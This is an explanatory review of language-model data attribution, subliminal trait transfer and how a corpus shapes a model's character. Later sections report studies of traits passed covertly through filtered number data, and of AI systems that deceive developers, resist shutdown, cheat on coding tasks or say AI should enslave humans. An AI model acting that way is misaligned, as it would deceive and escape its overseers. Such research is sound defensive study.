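Filtering reduced performance on three of the four patterns to about chance or below. The exception was "there", probably because the pattern is easy to learn and the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences.

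The researchers then used the methods to search five million training sentences. For each test pair that only the full model got right, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The next table gives the share of the top ten that contained the pattern, again for the largest corpus.

| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
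|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Question word order | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |

K-FAC did best on every pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. It did about as well as K-FAC on question word order and worse on "there" and negative polarity items, but scored 100% on reflexives. That score is weak evidence about causes, because the researchers had identified reflexive sentences by words such as "himself", which a keyword search was bound to find.

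K-FAC scored 30% on reflexives, but the other 70% of its choices were not necessarily wrong, because many contained part of the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and found that most of the 60,000 most influential sentences for each did not contain the pattern. Shared words did not explain their influence. Removing the most influential of these indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some of them were causes.

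These rankings also require an incorrect sentence for comparison, which a user tracing an ordinary output may not have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for "there" and question word order, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### Facts are harder to trace

Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then removed every sentence that mentions both parts of a fact the model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one part, unless that name was very common. Of the 659 facts the full model had learned, a model trained on the filtered text still got 398 right. As in earlier removal experiments, other text could partly replace the direct statements.

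For the 261 facts that the filtered model did not learn, no method found sentences with both names in its top ten more than 26% of the time. About two thirds of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one name. Some of these may have been real causes, since the filter had also removed many one-name sentences. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling gradients to a fixed length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

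Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more general reason why these methods miss documents that state a fact: the methods find a smaller share of those documents when there are more of them. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another gradient method. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were distinctive keywords.

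The prediction error is close to zero for tokens the model has learned to predict, so the token that states a learned fact contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient. Averaging over the whole document makes that small contribution even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with minus the log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], when computing the gradients. This divides each token's gradient by 1 − p, which makes it a hundred times larger when p is 0.99. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Together, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

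They also tested the changes on an existing benchmark of facts by retraining without the highest-ranked documents. With EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 30% using the standard scores and by 46% using the new ones. For TRAK, log-odds gradients alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. Retraining is better evidence than recall because it measures the effect that influence scores are meant to predict. A keyword search can find documents that state a fact, but it can't show whether the model depended on them.

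### Procedures behind reasoning

An answer to a new arithmetic problem may have no single source document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare reasoning with factual recall in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

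| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which Ruis and colleagues think explains its lower figure. The documents that influenced reasoning answers tended to show a method instead of the answer. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which used different numbers. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning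 answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained.

The sample is a small part of the corpus, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sample contained answers to many of the steps, but the documents with those answers did not rank highly. The work of Yu and colleagues suggests another possible reason for the low rankings. A capable model predicts the 3 in "7 − 4 = 3" with near certainty, so a document that states this sum produces almost no gradient at that token. This could explain why documents with the answers ranked low, but not why so many slope formulas ranked near the top.

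Ruis and colleagues checked their method on a fine-tuning set, where removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing others. They did not retrain either model without the procedural documents, so the evidence for the role of these documents in pretraining is suggestive but rests on estimated influence.

### Where induction heads come from

The query can also be a behaviour inside the model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads (attention heads that copy from earlier in the context) to particular training texts. They replaced the loss on the query with a measure of how strongly a head copies, and computed the gradients only for that head's weights.

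The most influential texts were highly repetitive, as expected for heads that copy. They included LaTeX, XML, program code, database rows, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

Chen and colleagues tested the link in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights by changing the data during the period when the heads form. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen texts had little effect. The researchers also had a language model write programs that generate similar repetitive text, and adding this text raised the heads' scores by 10–16%.

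But the induction heads eventually reached about the same strength whichever texts the researchers removed or repeated. They continued to develop even when the researchers excluded a random 95% of the texts from training during this period. The influential texts therefore affect when the heads form, but the heads do not depend on any small set of documents. Repetition is common enough that the model can also learn copying from the rest of the corpus.

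In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that it depends on them. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than near its start. Copying directly lowers the loss late in the text, so the result does not show that other kinds of in-context learning need induction heads. They also traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain those models to check the results.

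### When the formula's assumptions fail

The influence formula assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and its loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Researchers can make the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures) invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the score then no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models.

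Methods that follow the training run do not need a minimum. The simplest, TracIn, adds up

Σ η ∇L(z′)ᵀ ∇L(z)

over the steps that trained on z, using the weights and learning rate η at each step. This is close to Domingos's sum over the training path, and it credits an example for what it taught the model at the time, even if its gradient later vanished. The sum still assumes plain gradient steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the mismatch with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, as a major source of error and offers a correction. The remaining error depends on the learning rate and on how long a stretch of training the method covers.

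TracIn also leaves out how a change early in training would alter later steps. SOURCE and MAGIC try to account for this, but they take so much computation that they are hard to use for many queries. Methods that follow the training run can also fail. In Yu and colleagues' function test, recall stayed below 0.35 for the standard versions of both TracIn and SOURCE.

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models if they start from different random weights or use the data in a different order, and this difference can be larger than the effect of one document. There is therefore no single answer to what a model would have output without that document. A better question is how removing the document would change the output on average over many training runs, but measuring this takes even more computation.

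Another difficulty is that the query gradient covers every word of an output, including words unrelated to what the researcher wants to explain. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace it with the gradient of a concept's strength in the hidden vector. They tested this on models fine-tuned on half good and half bad data, such as a mix of sound and harmful medical advice. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples reduced the unwanted behaviour, and the method did best on all four datasets. A simplified version that only compares each example's hidden vector with the concept was about 20 times faster and often nearly as good.

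Researchers can also run the test in reverse. If training on a document changes the model's prediction of an output, training on the output should also change its prediction of the document. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) took ten gradient steps that made an output more likely and, separately, ten that made it less likely. They then ranked the training texts by how much each text's loss differed between the two resulting models. For four outputs of a small model trained on novels and other books, they removed the top-ranked 0.1–0.6% of the training texts and retrained. The loss on the outputs rose more than when they removed the texts chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. Retraining tests the counterfactual directly, but the experiment used only four outputs and a corpus of 2 million tokens.

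### Effects of groups of documents

Scores for single documents do not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the toy corpus, the influence estimate for one "blue" sentence is 0.043, so the estimates for five total 0.21. Removing all five would leave five sentences, two of them "blue", and raise the loss on "blue" by 0.56. Similarly, removing one copy of a duplicated passage may change almost nothing because the others remain, even if removing every copy would have prevented the model from learning it.

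*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt to make a Pythia model with 160 million weights less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and of odd tokens in harmless text. Suppressing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency.

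In that case, the causes were concentrated in a small share of the tokens. If an effect is instead spread thinly over a whole dataset, every document and token may have a score close to zero.

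## Can a model inherit a trait that no document states?

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. They used a system prompt to instruct a model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

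### Owls in number sequences

Researchers call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The teacher gets a system prompt with the trait and continues short lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
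3. The student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, trains on the remaining answers. It never sees the system prompt.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained one student on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats, and the student named the cat in 87% of its answers.

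Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the numbers. Other models couldn't detect it when used to judge the data, and putting the sequences in a prompt didn't reveal it either, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect, so it depends on their order as well as on how common each one is.

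The most informative control used a teacher and a student from different starting models. The effect then mostly disappeared, except between models that behaved very similarly. If the numbers contained hints about owls that any model could learn, the starting model should matter much less. Feng and colleagues later found weak transfer between different models.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

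Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared initialization matters. The core of the proof takes only a few lines for squared error.

Let w be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be w + d, where d is a small change that produces the trait. Let f(w) be the list of the network's outputs on any fixed set of inputs, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately f(w) + Jd.

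The student starts at w and trains to match the teacher's outputs. Its loss is half the squared difference between the two lists, so the gradient at w is Jᵀ[f(w) − f(w + d)], or approximately −JᵀJd. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore moves the student by

ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with d is

ηdᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖².

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and the step never points away from d. The sum is zero only if Jd is zero, which means that the teacher's change has no effect on the chosen outputs. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

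A simple network might have two weights, a and b, with an owl score of a − 2b and a number score of a + b. A gradient step that raises the owl score might change the teacher's weights by d = (0.1, −0.2). The teacher's owl score rises by 0.5 and its number score falls by 0.1. A student trained only to match the teacher's number score, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves by (−0.05, −0.05). Its number score also falls by 0.1, and its owl score rises by 0.05, although the training never measured the owl score.

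The full theorem concerns the loss that the teacher trained on. As Vo and colleagues summarise it, a small enough imitation step on any data can't increase that loss for the student. Besides a shared start, this requires the teacher's change to be a gradient step on the loss, so that d points in the direction that lowers it fastest. Otherwise the student can move towards the teacher's weights and still lose the trait. For example, if the teacher's change were (0.1, 0), its owl score and number score would both rise by 0.1, but the student would move by (0.05, 0.05) and its owl score would fall by 0.05.

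The argument also works for cross-entropy. For each prediction, the step becomes ηJᵀ[diag(p) − ppᵀ]Jd, where p is the vector of the student's probabilities and diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal. Its inner product with d is η times the variance, under p, of the changes in the teacher's logits, which can't be negative.

The theorem assumes that d is small and that the student takes a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps. It also doesn't directly cover the main owl experiment, where the teacher got its trait from a system prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so d is zero. The theorem is closer to a variant in which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to have the trait, and the student acquired it in that case too.

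### Many slight leanings

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect using only a model's probabilities. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r, they assume that

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩,

where the brackets stand for an inner product. The vector φ(s) represents the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) represents the user's prompt and the response together. Both have about 10,000 entries. This is the same as assuming that an enormous table of log-probabilities, with a row for every system prompt and a column for every prompt and response, has a low rank. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes, report that earlier measurements on a range of models support this assumption. The approximation improves steadily as the vectors get longer, and the pattern is absent from untrained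 models but emerges during pretraining.

Write φ(∅) for the vector without a system prompt. Adding the prompt s changes the log-probability of a response by

log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩.

If this number is positive, the example leans towards the trait. For responses that the prompted teacher wrote, the average is the KL divergence between the teacher's distributions with and without the system prompt, so the average is never negative. Number sequences from a teacher prompted to love owls therefore lean towards that trait on average, even if only slightly.

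Fine-tuning makes the examples more probable. If it leaves the ψ vectors roughly unchanged, it has to do this by moving φ(∅) towards the sum of the examples' ψ vectors, where their slight leanings towards the trait add up. Suppose each example contributes 0.05 in the trait direction and randomly either 1 or −1 in some other direction. After 100 examples, the trait total is 5 and the random total is typically about 10 in size. After 10,000, the totals are 500 and about 100. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had the system prompt.

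This account suggests that a teacher isn't necessary, because someone could pick examples that lean the right way from an ordinary dataset. Aden-Ali and colleagues did this with preference data, in which each prompt has a better response r⁺ and a worse one r⁻. They score each pair by

[log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)],

and train a student on the pairs with the highest scores. For example, let s be an instruction to answer only in Spanish, and let both responses be in English. Without the instruction, their log-probabilities might be −40 and −42. With it, both become very unlikely, perhaps −90 and −95. The gap has grown from 2 to 5, so the pair scores 3 even though it contains no Spanish.

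*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the language experiment. The researchers took a standard preference dataset for training assistants, kept only the English examples, and had OLMo2-7B-Instruct score them. They then fine-tuned student models on the top-scoring tenth and asked them general-knowledge questions in English, without a system prompt. Students trained on the examples chosen for Spanish answered in Spanish. In another test, the researchers removed every example that mentioned a chosen animal. One student in this test warned about "the elephant in the bushes" when explaining household budgeting.

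Unlike most transfer through numbers, this effect crosses model families, so one model can select the data and a model from another family can acquire the trait. Under the theory, this can happen if the two models have similar ψ vectors. Vo and colleagues report a conjecture by Aden-Ali and colleagues that these vectors are similar across models for ordinary language but not for number sequences.

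*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that the selected pairs strengthen a trait more than randomly chosen pairs do. The comparison matters because an ordinary dataset contains examples that lean towards and away from many traits, and most of these leanings should cancel out unless someone selects for one of them.

### What does the student learn?

One of several proposed explanations for what happens inside the student is that it learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its hidden vectors. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the trait prompt acts on the teacher mostly like a steering vector, which the student learns to imitate.

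The teacher's vector is the average change that the trait prompt makes to the hidden vectors. Removing this vector while the prompted teacher wrote numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on students. Adding it to a model without the trait prompt caused that model's numbers to pass on the trait. In trained students, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait behaviour, so a single vector explains much of the effect but not all.

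The steering account also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in each of three models and found that students were more likely to acquire a preference if adding the teacher's vector directly also produced it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn these preferences from numbers either.

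A steering vector changes both the model's favourite animal and arbitrary details of its output, such as the next digit. Filtering out references to the animal leaves only the arbitrary details, which differ from model to model. Consistent with this, steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is arbitrary. A teacher told to love cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such an association, so the researchers added noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. A workshop abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives 2.7 and 1.8, so the direction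 of the effect is more certain than its size.

Their results conflict with the steering account in one respect. When the researchers used a steering vector to give the teacher its preference, the student's hidden vectors shifted along that same vector, most strongly at the layer where they had added it. Students showed no such shift when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, even though their own preferences changed about as much or more.

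The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe built their "cat" vector from questions about animals, while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the trait prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the steering explanation.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that similar traits often have similar effects, so the link between traits and numbers is not completely arbitrary. In one case, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of the 900 tests, and a closely related trait did so in 56.4% of them.

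Zhao and Zhong also added each teacher's vector to an untrained student and compared the resulting pattern of gains with the pattern from training on number sequences. The correlation was 0.80 for colours but only 0.35 for trees. The numbers can still be arbitrary if similar traits have similar vectors and similar vectors change the numbers in similar ways.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation based on the neural tangent kernel. It uses a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a small network classifies handwritten digits and also has "ghost" outputs with no task. The teacher trains on digits. The student trains only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise, yet it classifies digits much better than chance.

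Let M be the kernel that links the digit logits for an image to the ghost outputs for a noise input. If the teacher took one gradient step on the image, with learning rate η_T and prediction error p − y, then one imitation step changes the student's digit logits by approximately

−ηη_T MMᵀ(p − y).

MMᵀ has the same form as JᵀJ, so the change never points away from the one that would correct the error. M has one column per ghost output, so a student trained on only a few ghost outputs receives little of the correction. Experiments on the digit network confirmed that the number of ghost outputs matters and that the student needs the teacher's starting weights. Over many steps the kernels change, and the formula only partly holds.

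The kernel and steering accounts are compatible, because the kernel describes how each update changes the model's outputs on other inputs, and the combined effect of those updates could be a steering vector. The kernel account is more general, but so far only the steering account has helped predict which preferences a language model will pass on.

### Does the effect need low-rank fine-tuning?

Many of these experiments trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. An adapter changes each weight matrix by adding a product BA of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in B. A rank-1 adapter for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 2,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in full fine-tuning.

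Nief and colleagues found that transfer from 10,000 sequences rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, so they called the effect an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and reported that the student needs an adaptive optimiser like Adam. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, and students reached a similarly low loss without acquiring the trait. Nief and colleagues had transferred traits with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

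In November 2026, Feng and colleagues resolved much of the dispute by varying the learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was too low for the smallest adapters. With the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased from 1 to 256. Training on more data also produced the trait in cases where earlier attempts had failed.

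| How the student trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, 25,800 sequences | Names the cat 87% of the time |
| All weights, 25,800 sequences | Names the cat 3% of the time |
| All weights, 500,000 sequences | Strong transfer |
| Plain gradient descent, 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times | No transfer |
| Plain gradient descent, 100,000 different sequences, same number of steps | Transfer |
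| AdamW, 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times | Transfer |

So neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary, although both can determine whether a small dataset passes on a trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, for students trained on 100,000 number sequences, the average gain in the trait's log-probability fell only from 3.87 nats at LoRA rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. Students trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher also generated more pictures of cats, even with full fine-tuning.

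Feng and colleagues suggest that low rank helps because it favours simple changes to the model. A student can fit the numbers by memorising them or by making the change that the trait prompt would make. Memorising requires a more complex change with every new sequence, but the trait-like change doesn't. Penalties that keep the weight changes small support this explanation, since they let rank-256 students acquire the trait from 10,000 sequences, which they otherwise barely did. The explanation resembles how models shift from memorising texts to learning shared patterns when a dataset outgrows their capacity. But Feng and colleagues tested mainly simple preferences and expect that more complex traits may need higher ranks.

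The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained rank-32 students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using three different system prompts, then tested each student with all three. The table shows how often the answers mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
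| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

With each test prompt, the two students trained with a different prompt gave similar results, so their training probably had little effect under that test prompt. A test that doesn't use the system prompt from training could therefore miss the trait almost entirely.

### Traits over ten generations

Developers increasingly train models on text from other models, so a trait could pass through a series of models. Vo and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned a teacher on 90 answers that named the owl and had it generate 30,000 number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed a filter, and used that copy to generate sequences for the next. They ran three of these chains, each for ten generations.

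The researchers counted answers that mentioned owls. They also measured how far the hidden vectors had moved in the same direction as the teachers of the other two chains.

| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Shift in the hidden vectors, relative to the teacher | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The first step halved the rate, and each later step kept about 90% of it on average.

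The two-weight network suggests one reason why the trait weakens most at the first step. Its first student moved by (−0.05, −0.05) and kept only a tenth of the teacher's gain in the owl score. A second student that copies the first one's number score makes the same move, so it loses nothing more. The first step removes the part of the trait that does not affect the numbers, and the rest is easier to copy. In real chains, each student learns from a limited sample and copies imperfectly, so the trait keeps fading.

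The internal change persisted after the behaviour disappeared. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of their 180 answers, but their hidden vectors were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. Vo and colleagues added one of these students' shifts to the original model, which then mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even with the empty prompt.

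These chains are probably more durable than most, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for having teachers whose number sequences passed the filter at a high rate. Across the eight teachers they trained, which differed only in their random seeds, that rate ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few sequences passed the filter and its student did not acquire the trait.

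Roe and colleagues (2026) also restarted from the original model in each generation, but trained on text that openly showed the trait. According to Vo and colleagues, the seven traits they tested mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, writing quality fell.

Ten generations are too few to show whether the owl preference would eventually disappear or settle at a low level. Each student also learned from only one predecessor, whereas a real corpus mixes text from people and many models. Whether a trait can persist through that mixing is an open question.

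## How do the attitudes and characters in the data shape a model's behaviour?

Models learn most attitudes from text that shows them openly, written by or about people, fictional characters and AI systems that have them. Learning a preference from number sequences is unusual.

A next-token predictor learns to infer who is speaking, just as it learns to recognise a weather report, because doing so lowers its loss. In a novel, the reply to "Where were you last night?" depends on whether the character is a liar, and in a forum thread, the next comment depends on the commenter's politics.

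*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user of an AI assistant is interacting with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is.

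If a model treats the assistant roughly as a character learned from its training corpus, the assistant's behaviour in situations that post-training did not cover depends on what the corpus makes likely for such a character. Suppose the corpus contains obliging AI characters, who resist being shut down in 5% of scenes, and scheming ones, who resist in 90%. If the words "You are an AI assistant" leave a 30% probability that the character is a schemer, the model should write a scene of resistance with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31. More documents about obliging AIs would lower this figure, even if they never mentioned the model.

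### Changing what the corpus says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text.
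- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discuss AI or portray hostile non-human minds, such as HAL 9000. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating other documents.
- Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI took an aligned action, meaning one that respects its developers' intentions and human oversight. In the other's it took a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

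The synthetic documents took many forms, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

The researchers then asked each model questions that described a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the synthetic data included thousands of documents about similar scenarios. The other 1,503 were held out, meaning no documents were written for them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

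| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned documents had a small effect that did not carry over.

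Just 1% of the text may have mattered so much because few ordinary web pages describe an AI weighing up whether to deceive its developers. Five billion tokens on such choices probably outnumber everything else the model has seen about them. That scarcity may also explain why adding aligned documents worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the model trained on filtered text saw almost no AIs in such situations.

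The kind of document also mattered. In a separate test, the researchers added long stories with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well. Much of a long story is plot and scenery, and the stories were also less similar to the test questions.

### What two-option questions can show

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% does not show a strong leaning either way, though guessing cannot explain a score of 9%. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so part of the gap between it and the filtered model may come from how it handled the format.

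Even a reliable score shows only which of two listed actions the model predicts an AI assistant would take, not what the model would do during a long task with no listed options. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They also had the resources for only one training run per condition, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs on the same data.

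A model can also have a low rate of misaligned choices without specially added documents. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size with no such additions, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time after its own post-training. The model with added aligned documents did so 13% of the time after post-training.

### Which effects survive post-training?

All the models went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only late in training. The table shows how often each model, with no system prompt, chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents.

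| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned documents in a final billion tokens | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned documents in a final billion tokens | 1% | 15% |

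The models with aligned documents kept an advantage, although post-training raised their rates of misaligned choices by 4 to 18 percentage points. The researchers suggest this is because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

In the third row, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the models that saw such documents only late in training ended up worse behaved than the unfiltered one, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet explained why the timing matters.

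OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. The gaps mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In chat, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding problems where it might cheat, the three copies had about the same average score.

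OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment more salient to the model. The experiment used only about 340 million tokens of documents and added them late, so it does not rule out larger effects. It is still good evidence that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

### From insecure code to a bad character

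A developer can also change an assistant's character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

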